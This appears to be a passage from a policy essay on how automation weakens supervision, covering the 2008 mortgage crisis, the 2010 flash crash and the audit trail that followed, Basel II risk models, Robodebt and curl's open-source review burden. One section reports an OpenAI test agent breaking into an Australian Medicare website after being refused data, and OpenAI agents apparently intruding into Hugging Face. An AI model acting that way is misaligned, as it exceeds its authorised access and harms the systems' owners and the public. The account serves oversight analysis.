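Lenders were already selling most of their loans before Loan Prospector existed. Bubb and Kaufman report that they securitized 65.3% of new mortgages by value in 1993 and 67.6% in 2006. In 1993, however, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac protected most of the investors against default. Because the two companies bore the losses, they had good reason to police lenders. By 2006, private pools without such a guarantee had taken over much of the riskiest lending.

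Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had gone furthest in automating underwriting, yet their loans performed much better than those in private securities. Among borrowers with scores below 660, the Commission found that 6.2% of the two companies' loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of loans in private securities. The private loans often had riskier terms, so who bore the losses can't explain the whole difference. Still, the difference would be surprising if automated underwriting had been the main cause of the crisis.

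Automation did contribute to the other two causes. Scores made it possible to price thousands of loans that nobody had examined, which made the loans easier to sell. Scores also hid the loss of soft information, because a pool of loans from careless lenders could have the same average score as a pool from careful ones. Lenders, investors and raters all used the same few variables, so none of them could easily notice that the borrowers behind the scores had changed.

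The evidence suggests that replacing underwriters with software directly caused only a small part of the crisis, and perhaps none of it where lenders or guarantors still bore the losses. A larger part came from combining standardized scores with the sale of loans, which left the people who could have asked borrowers the right questions with little reason to do so. Even that part is limited, because falling house prices would have hurt well-screened borrowers too, and probably explain some of the prediction error that Rajan and colleagues measured.

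## Automated trading and the regulators' view of the market

Before 2008, bank regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules and so shared the blind spots of investors who relied on the same ratings. In 2010, when share prices crashed and recovered within minutes, stock market regulators had the more basic problem that they could not see who had done what.

An industry's automation can weaken its supervisor in four ways. Events can happen too fast for the supervisor's records to keep up. The supervisor can also have fewer experienced practitioners to recruit, come to rely on the firms' own models, or buy its tools from the same vendors as the firms. In each case, the harm falls outside the firm that automates.

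### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees American shares and most options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. According to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Then one institution used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall in prices to other markets within minutes.

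The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary of the two agencies' joint report, which explains how the program worsened the crash. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When high-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

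The agencies published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

It took so long partly because no single record followed an order from one market to the next. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had a system for tracking orders, but it did not yet cover all listed shares. The options exchanges had a separate one. Regulators had to ask brokers which customers were behind a trade. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining such sources as cumbersome and prone to error, because the systems often lacked the common fields needed to match records of the same order.

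Better records would not have answered every question about the crash. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it by placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel. The joint report had not identified him. The futures exchange had his orders in its records, but investigators had to know what pattern to look for.

### A record that took fourteen years

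The SEC's quickest remedy was MIDAS, a system it began using in 2013. MIDAS collects the exchanges' own data feeds, about a billion records a day, and lets staff replay how prices and orders moved. These feeds don't show which customers placed the orders.

The more ambitious remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records each order from when a broker receives it, through any changes and transfers, to its execution or cancellation. The SEC proposed it within weeks of the crash, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA declared it fully operational in July 2024. It covers shares and options but not futures, so the futures sale that the joint report blamed for the crash would still not appear in it.

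In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* adds that building the system had already cost more than $500 million.

Trading produced far more data than planned, so waste alone can't explain the overrun. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. Dividing the 2025 budget by that volume gives roughly $1.60 per million records, less than half the original estimate of $3.80. Options quotes, which computers post and withdraw continuously, grew from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

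This growth is an external cost of automated trading. Under the funding model that the SEC approved in March 2026, the exchange (or FINRA), the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee on every trade, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. A firm that posts a thousand quotes and trades on one of them adds at least a thousand records but triggers a fee only on the trade. Charging for quotes would correct this, but market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) might then post fewer quotes, which would hurt investors. The exchanges have instead proposed leaving options market makers' quotes out of the audit trail, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). That would save money but also hide much of what these market makers' computers do.

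### Who should pay for it

A complete record of the market is close to a public good because honest investors benefit from it whether or not they pay. As with other public goods, everyone in the industry wants somebody else to pay. The SEC's 2023 funding order let the exchanges and FINRA pass all their costs for the system on to brokers while keeping control of it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order, partly for that reason and partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025). The ruling left the audit trail in place. Market participants challenged the replacement funding model in the same court within days of its approval, and a separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

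Meanwhile, the SEC has cut back the Consolidated Audit Trail. According to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), amendments in March 2026 save $50–70 million a year, partly by shortening how long data is kept. The system's 2026 budget is about $156 million. The SEC has also stopped the collection of names, addresses and years of birth to protect investors' privacy, so regulators who want to know who placed an order must still ask brokers, much as they did in 2010.

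In August 2026, SEC chairman Atkins said in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that investors and firms wanted the agency to take more responsibility for running and funding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In November the SEC (2026) proposed to take CAT over from its 29 owners and fund it with money from Congress. Public funding is the usual answer to a free-rider problem, and the agency that needs the data would decide how much to collect. But CAT would then depend on annual budget negotiations. Atkins did not expect the transition to be complete until late 2027.

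### Fewer practitioners to recruit

A regulator needs people who can tell a suspicious order from an ordinary one, and many of them learn to do so by trading. If 1,000 people traded a product by hand and 3% of them would work for the regulator at government pay, the regulator would have 30 candidates. If software reduced the number of traders to 200, it would have six candidates and more orders to examine. The programmers who write trading software can replace some of the missing candidates and may suit the work better, but their employers can usually pay them more than a regulator can.

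The evidence for such a shortage is mostly indirect. The SEC bought MIDAS from Tradeworx, which also ran its own high-speed trading, and this suggests that the necessary expertise lay in the industry. But the SEC may equally have bought the system because that was cheaper than building one. In Germany, bank supervisors did not have enough staff to examine all the banks' risk models at once, so they generally examined them in the order the banks applied. That shows a shortage of examiners, but not that automation had shrunk the pool of recruits.

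### Banks that estimate their own risk

Those German examinations were part of a reform that made supervisors much more dependent on the firms they supervised. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is their owners' money, so that the owners bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The older rules required the same proportion of capital for almost every unsecured loan to a company. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and required less capital when that estimate was lower.

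Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether these estimates were accurate. They used the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new method. These banks couldn't switch all their loans at once, because supervisors first had to approve the models for each portfolio. For several years, the same bank therefore held some loans whose estimates affected its capital and others whose estimates did not. Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had switched its loan to the new method. Both banks were estimating how likely the same company was to default within a year.

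When two banks estimated the same company's probability of default in the same year, the bank whose capital depended on the estimate reported a figure 22–29% lower than the other bank's. If the other bank put the chance at 1%, this bank would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%. The table compares all the loans of the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate affects the bank's capital | Estimate does not affect it |
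|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The financial crisis can't explain why the banks underestimated defaults on loans under the new method, since they did not underestimate defaults on loans still under the old rules. They also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they probably knew about the risk. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new method, an increase of 76%.

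The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital. They were also larger for loans made just after the reform than for loans made just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. But banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched, so Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who knows a borrower is in trouble has less reason to enter that in a model if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement.

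The models that supervisors had approved were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. The problem was that each bank's estimates set its own capital requirement, and human loan officers' estimates would probably have drifted in the same way. Automation mattered because it made the estimates so hard to check. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, whereas a fixed requirement needs hardly any checking.

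Other people bore part of the cost, because a bank with too little capital is more likely to need a rescue. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to smaller banks that stayed with the old rules. Behn and colleagues did not weigh these costs against the benefits of the extra credit.

### Buying from the same vendors

A supervisor could check a bank's estimates by running the same borrowers through another model. Behn and colleagues mention RiskCalc, a commercial product from Moody's, as a prominent model for company loans. If the bank and its supervisor both used RiskCalc, the check would not be independent.

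The same could happen with language models. The European Central Bank's supervisors search and analyse documents with an AI tool called Athena. If a bank drafts a risk report with a language model and its supervisor summarizes the report with the same model, the summary may omit the same weaknesses as the draft. The danger is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how often supervisors and firms use the same models or how much harm results.

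Shared infrastructure is easier to document than shared errors of judgment, and its failures are easier to notice. Amazon's cloud service hosts the Consolidated Audit Trail and some of Nasdaq's options exchanges, so one outage could interrupt both trading and the regulators' record of it.

### The Medicare portal

Governments that supervise AI developers depend on them for access to models and news of what has gone wrong. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how strong this dependence can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, OpenAI had an AI agent research medical spending in an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read internal files and non-public statistics,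 but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident in a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the website offline | 88 |
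| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between its discovery and its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an inbox for public tips, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

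At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would have been better to give partial information sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the break-in might never have become known without the company's email.

The AI Safety Institute could have missed this even if it had tested every model OpenAI sold, because the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards. To catch it, the institute would have needed the records of OpenAI's own test runs and people to read them. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of such data for similar incidents. At that rate, a year of searching would cost more than the Consolidated Audit Trail's entire 2026 budget. Few governments could afford to repeat the search, so most have to trust the company's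 account. OpenAI's models do part of the searching, and they may share blind spots with the agents they are checking. Laws that require outside audits could improve access to such records but would not reduce the cost of reading them.

### When automation gives supervisors a better view

OpenAI could find the break-in two months later because it had kept records of billions of runs. A human researcher who tampered with a government website would probably have left much less evidence. Electronic trading also leaves a fuller record than the trading it replaced. Regulators used to gather trading data on paper questionnaires, and the SEC has had to relax the audit trail's requirements for what traders say aloud on exchange floors.

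In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) calls the audit trail essential to supervision. FINRA has an interest in keeping the system because its subsidiary operates it. But the SEC reached a similar conclusion after reviewing hundreds of comments, and its proposal would keep the system while changing who controls and pays for it. The complaints that led to the proposal mainly concerned cost, governance and privacy, and few people want to return to the patchwork of 2010.

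The German study gives the best example of what a supervisor can do with such records. The central bank's loan register contained two banks' estimates for the same company and later showed whether the company had defaulted. Nobody could have compared loan officers' unwritten impressions so easily. The banks' underestimates were smaller for companies with a public credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could easily have spotted a difference between the rating and the bank's estimate, though only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating. The gap between predicted and actual defaults appeared in every year from 2008 to 2012, even though the central bank was collecting the figures that revealed it.

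Automation therefore improves a supervisor's view when the supervisor gets the records without waiting for the firm to volunteer them, and can compare them with something the firm doesn't control, such as actual defaults or a rival's estimate. The supervisor also needs staff who know what to look for and have the authority to act. For shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail meets the first requirement. The Australian government had no comparable source for OpenAI's agents. Its staff did use its own website's logs to check OpenAI's account, but only after they had learned from the email where to look.

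Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome the law. Such a law could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before the discovery, when neither the company nor the agency knew anything had happened.

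## Australia's automated welfare debts

The Australian government couldn't act on the Medicare break-in until it knew about it. But a few years earlier, the agency that runs Medicare and pays welfare benefits had kept a far more harmful system going after lawyers, staff and tribunal members had pointed out what was wrong. Under this scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, software calculated that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits, and the government demanded the money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, gives the fullest account.

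### What staff used to check

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. People with irregular earnings can easily misreport them, so for years the Department of Human Services compared what recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Before the department could claim a debt, an officer read the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

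Robodebt kept the comparison and automated the steps that followed. The recipient got a letter with the income figure from her employer and instructions to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or agreed with the figure, the software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, recalculated her benefit for each fortnight and demanded repayment of the overpayment it had calculated, usually with a 10% penalty. The system was rule-based software rather than artificial intelligence. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of rigid business rules that could not depart from a few defined actions.

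The government adopted the plan in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums from here on are in Australian dollars). The department meant to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times as many as staff had handled. By late 2016 it was sending out 20,000 letters a week. In forecasting the savings, the government seems to have assumed that all these discrepancies would lead to debts worth collecting. But staff had already reviewed the worst files from those years and had probably found most of the money.

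### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman's benefit is $500 a fortnight. She keeps all of it if she earns up to $300 a fortnight, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above that. For the first ten fortnights of the financial year she earns $1,300 a fortnight in a shop and claims nothing. Then the shop closes, and she lives on the full benefit for the other sixteen. Her employer reports that she earned $13,000 for the year, and the software divides that by 26.

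| Per fortnight | Ten fortnights in work | Sixteen fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,300 | $0 |
| What the software assumes she earned | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | none claimed | $400 |

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $100 in each of the sixteen fortnights and charges someone who owes nothing $1,600, plus a $160 penalty. Averaging would have done no harm if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to report the financial year.

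Averaging can also understate a real debt. If she had wrongly drawn the full benefit while she was working, she would owe $5,000, because she was entitled to no benefit while earning $1,300 a fortnight. The software would have calculated a debt of only $2,600 before the penalty.

Staff had sometimes used averages before Robodebt, but usually when the recipient agreed that her income had been steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had good reason to know that averages were unreliable. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

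When newspapers began to report false debts, the department replied that about 80% of the letters it had sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured the system's accuracy, because the debts themselves could be false. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

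### Who did the checking instead

The scheme shifted the work of finding out what people had actually earned from the department to the recipients it was accusing, who were much worse placed to do it. Officers could legally require employers to produce records, but recipients could only ask, and some employers had closed or were unhelpful. The scheme also reached back about five years, while the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. It probably created more work for other people than it saved the department.

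In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed in the budget. Some had moved house or no longer read messages from an agency they had stopped dealing with. The designers had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to reply online. Under the old procedure, an officer who got no answer could still ask the employer, but Robodebt calculated a debt from averaged income when a recipient did not reply.

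Legal aid offices and community legal centres took on some of the work. The Royal Commission recommended that the federal government take their role during the scheme into account when it next considers their funding. Other recipients appealed to a tribunal, where some got the kind of check that staff used to do. When a tribunal member set a debt aside, the department followed the member's direction to gather other evidence for that person but kept averaging income for everyone else.

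Some of the work also came back to the department, which had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers to deal with enquiries because the website worked so badly. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister who later answered for the scheme quoted the Commission's figures of $971 million to set up, run and wind back the scheme, and about $565 million for its net cost to the government. The difference of roughly $406 million is presumably what the scheme saved, against the $1.7 billion the government had expected from the whole package.

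### Why the tribunal's findings did not stop it

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could review a debt and replace the department's decision with its own. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that from 2016 to 2022, members at the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Kyrou, a judge, headed the tribunal when he gave these figures.

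In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average doesn't prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal.

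The department could lose such cases and keep using averaging because first-tier hearings are private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would usually have produced a published ruling. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against one appeal because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also did not tell later applicants, or the members who heard their cases, about the adverse decisions. It justified its continued use of averaging by pointing out that not every member had rejected the method.

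Carney had caught an error that affected everyone with an averaged debt, but his decision stayed private, so each of them had to start again. Investors before 2008 likewise never saw Clayton Holdings' loan reviews.

Even inside the department, the findings did not reach the people who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of appeals admitted she had never read Carney's decision. The secretary of the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but the Commission found that nobody had told the secretary about them.

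Other checks failed too. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether averaging was lawful. Social Services first withheld its own lawyers' 2014 advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, then gave a false explanation of why that advice no longer mattered. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legal basis in his report. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so on that question it would probably have been better to have no report at all. The Administrative Review Council could have noticed the pattern in the tribunal's decisions, but it had lost its funding in the same budget that launched Robodebt.

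The courts ended the practice. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages could not prove a debt without other evidence of steady earnings over exactly the period in question. The government settled a second case, Amato, in which the Federal Court declared that averaged income did not establish a debt. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's decision, the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

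### Repayments and settlements

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action for $112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. More than half the recipients got less than $300 from the settlement, and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

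The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the government had not handed over during the class action. According to a timeline by the recipients' law firm, Gordon Legal, reposted by North Coast Voices, the documents showed that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In September 2024 the firm appealed against the first settlement and accused officials of abusing their public office. A year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the deal in June 2026, with up to $73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028.

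TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost at $2.4 billion. That figure appears to include debts the government cancelled before anybody had paid them, so it overstates what taxpayers will spend. The costs came five to eleven years after the 2015 budget, so they can't have mattered much to the people who wrote it.

A refund also leaves a good deal of harm uncompensated, including the evenings people spent looking for old payslips and their fear of debt collectors. According to TRT World, the inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. By July 2017 the minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families partly blamed the scheme, but he did not order a full review of it. In 2025 the Attorney-General told parliament that the most significant harm could not be measured in money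 (Attorney-General's Department, *Questions without notice*).

### Whether more reviewers would have helped

Robodebt fits only half of the commons claim well. The department cut its own checking and left recipients, legal centres, tribunals and courts to deal with the consequences, without giving them a say. The other half is a poor fit because Australia did not run short of people who could see the error. Government lawyers saw it before the scheme began, and compliance staff, tribunal members and welfare groups saw it soon afterwards.

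The scheme's history also suggests that keeping people in the process would not have been enough. From July 2015, while the online system was being developed, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases, and its use of averaging rose dramatically. In early 2017, after the public outcry, the department restored a manual step before the software calculated an averaged debt, but averaging continued for more than two years. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns against mistaking a human presence for human judgment, but some of the department's staff did exercise judgment and still could not change anything. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then with her directors, and in January 2017 with the head of the department, who failed to engage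 with them.

Software that collected fortnightly pay records from employers before claiming a debt would have made far fewer false debts, even with no extra reviewers, so automation as such was not the cause. Officials also knew about the legal problem. After the lawyers objected, officials took the word "averaging" out of the proposal, and Cabinet approved a version that promised no change in how the department assessed income.

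The unlawful rule and the officials who defended it seem to deserve most of the blame, but automation made the damage much larger. Staff reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 19 years to reach the 381,000 people who later got refunds. The department also had a reason to leave weak cases alone when it had to pay an officer to investigate each one, and it lost that reason once a claim cost almost nothing to make.

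Reviewers therefore needed the power to stop the method as well as to see that it was wrong. Some later reforms try to give them that power. The tribunal's successor must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, can compel a department to attend a hearing, and can send an important question to a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. It must also report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks that, with these powers, the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. That may be optimistic about the ministers' response, since they had already defended the scheme through three months of press reports about false debts, but a published ruling would have been harder for them to dismiss than a newspaper story. Kyrou concedes that a department could still avoid such a ruling by settling on the applicant's terms, as Human Services tried to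 do with Masterton, though the tribunal's president could then take the matter directly to ministers.

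## Open-source software and the loss of checks along a supply chain

A single government ran Robodebt and could have stopped it at any time. Nobody has that authority over open-source software, whose developers publish their code and let anyone use it, change it or build it into a product. Much of this code passes through several organizations before it reaches a user, and each decides for itself how much to check.

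### From a maintainer to a user's machine

The program curl transfers data over networks, and its library, libcurl, lets other programs do the same. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. The software has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

A change to curl starts with a contributor, who may be a volunteer and a stranger to the project. A maintainer, one of the few people who can accept changes, reads the code, and automated tests run on it. Packagers then add the finished release to a Linux distribution, an operating system that combines thousands of such projects. They mainly check that it builds and works with the rest of the distribution, and rarely read every line. Vendors such as Apple and Microsoft include curl in their own systems, and thousands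 of Windows applications use libcurl. Some of these companies probably test it thoroughly and others hardly at all. Finally, a customer's IT department may scan for versions with known flaws.

Open-source code doesn't come with information about who checks what. Apple has shipped curl with every version of its Mac operating system since September 2001. Daniel Stenberg writes in his blog's archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that Apple has never sponsored the project or bought support, and has hardly ever been in touch. Apple's engineers may check curl carefully, but curl's developers wouldn't know.

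Stenberg also describes a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of libcurl among its Windows system files. The company asked the curl team to update the file. The team couldn't, because an unidentified application had installed it and only that application's developer could safely replace it. The last check in the chain had worked, but the people who noticed the problem couldn't fix it.

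### Five checks that each miss one error in five

Engineers call this kind of protection defense in depth. Several checks follow one another, and an error does harm only if all of them miss it. The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, compared the checks to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has shifting holes that open and close, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Reason distinguished slips by people on duty from what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing, which managers may create years before an accident. Dropping a check creates a latent condition that usually does no immediate harm, because the remaining checks still catch the errors it would have caught.

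Suppose the curl project, a distribution, a vendor, an application maker and a customer check the same code in turn. Each independently misses 20% of the errors that reach it. Of 10,000 errors, 2,000 get past the first check, 400 past the second and 3.2 past the fifth.

| Checks remaining | Errors that reach users, per 10,000 | Increase from the latest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 12.8 |
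| 3 | 80 | 64 |
| 2 | 400 | 320 |

An organization that drops its check because the other four remain expects 12.8 more errors to reach users. If three organizations reason this way at the same time, together they expect 38.4 more errors, but the actual increase is 396.8. 4% of errors now get through, 125 times as many as before. Even an organization that cared about every user would therefore misjudge the harm if it didn't know what the others were doing.

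The customer at the end of the chain would also be misled by its own records. With all five checks in place, it sees only 16 of the 10,000 errors and catches about 13 of them, so its check looks like a waste of money. So few errors reach it because the other four checks are working. If the customer knew that three of those four had gone, it would expect 2,000 errors and would probably keep its reviewers. But an open-source licence doesn't normally oblige anyone to tell the authors or other users how they test the code, and no organization is responsible for counting the checks.

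In real supply chains, a packager who tests whether curl builds isn't looking for a flaw in how it handles passwords, and reviewers who use the same tools may not be independent. Losing one check could therefore have a larger effect than the table shows, or almost none.

### Errors that outsiders caught

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer investigating a slight delay in logins, discovered that a maintainer of xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, had hidden a backdoor in it. The project's other maintainer had missed it, and several distributions had already included the code in test versions.

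In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a maintainer stopped malicious code by refusing to accept it.

These cases show that a person outside the responsible organization can catch a problem that other checks missed. They can't show how often that happens, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. Freund's discovery also depended a good deal on luck, since checking xz wasn't his job.

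### What a report costs the people who read it

Outsiders can also use up a project's capacity to check. From 2019, curl paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a security team of seven that received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually involved several team members.

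Language models then made it very easy to write a plausible report. One report described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and the project closed the bounty on 1 February.

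The false reports then nearly disappeared, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) found that reports since March had been mostly accurate and arrived at twice the 2025 rate. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him of the same trend. In 2025 curl received a report about every 50 hours, according to *Nödrop* in the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of May 18, 2026, curl received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. For several days in October it received about ten a day.

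Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl. In May he wrote that he was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on security reports. One person's hours don't show the workload of maintainers in general. For the curl team, if each report took only four hours of one person's time, ten reports a day would fill the working days of five people. Several members of the team do this work in the evenings and on weekends.

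The person who sends a report bears very little of this cost. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk, Stenberg (2026) quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review, but a stranger who scans curl pays only for the scan and leaves the review to the maintainers.

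### How the curl team rationed its time

The maintainers can't ignore the reports, because some of the flaws are real. Stenberg (2026) points out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if they refuse to list a genuine flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, somebody else can have it listed.

Instead, the project stopped handling vulnerability reports for July 2026, except for companies with paid support contracts. That gave worried companies a reason to buy a contract, but no new customers did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have been free-riding, since they would get any fix in the next release without paying.

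On 26 October the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public. Anyone can now help judge whether a flaw is real and whether the fix is complete, which may spread the work among more people. Attackers also see the flaw a little earlier, but this may matter less than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, argues in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find again the next day.

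The team also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, after a steep rise in proposals written with AI. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, that he suspects some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents have produced. An author who understands her own code is the first check in the chain, and if she doesn't understand it, the maintainer has to do her checking as well as his own.

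The same change is happening inside large companies. Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and that engineers approve it. But Google pays those engineers and is harmed if they are careless, whereas a contributor who sends curl a bad change loses very little.

### Paused reward programmes

Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The software company Nextcloud had paused its programme in April for a similar reason. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs such programmes for other companies, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March,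 and that most were false or poor.

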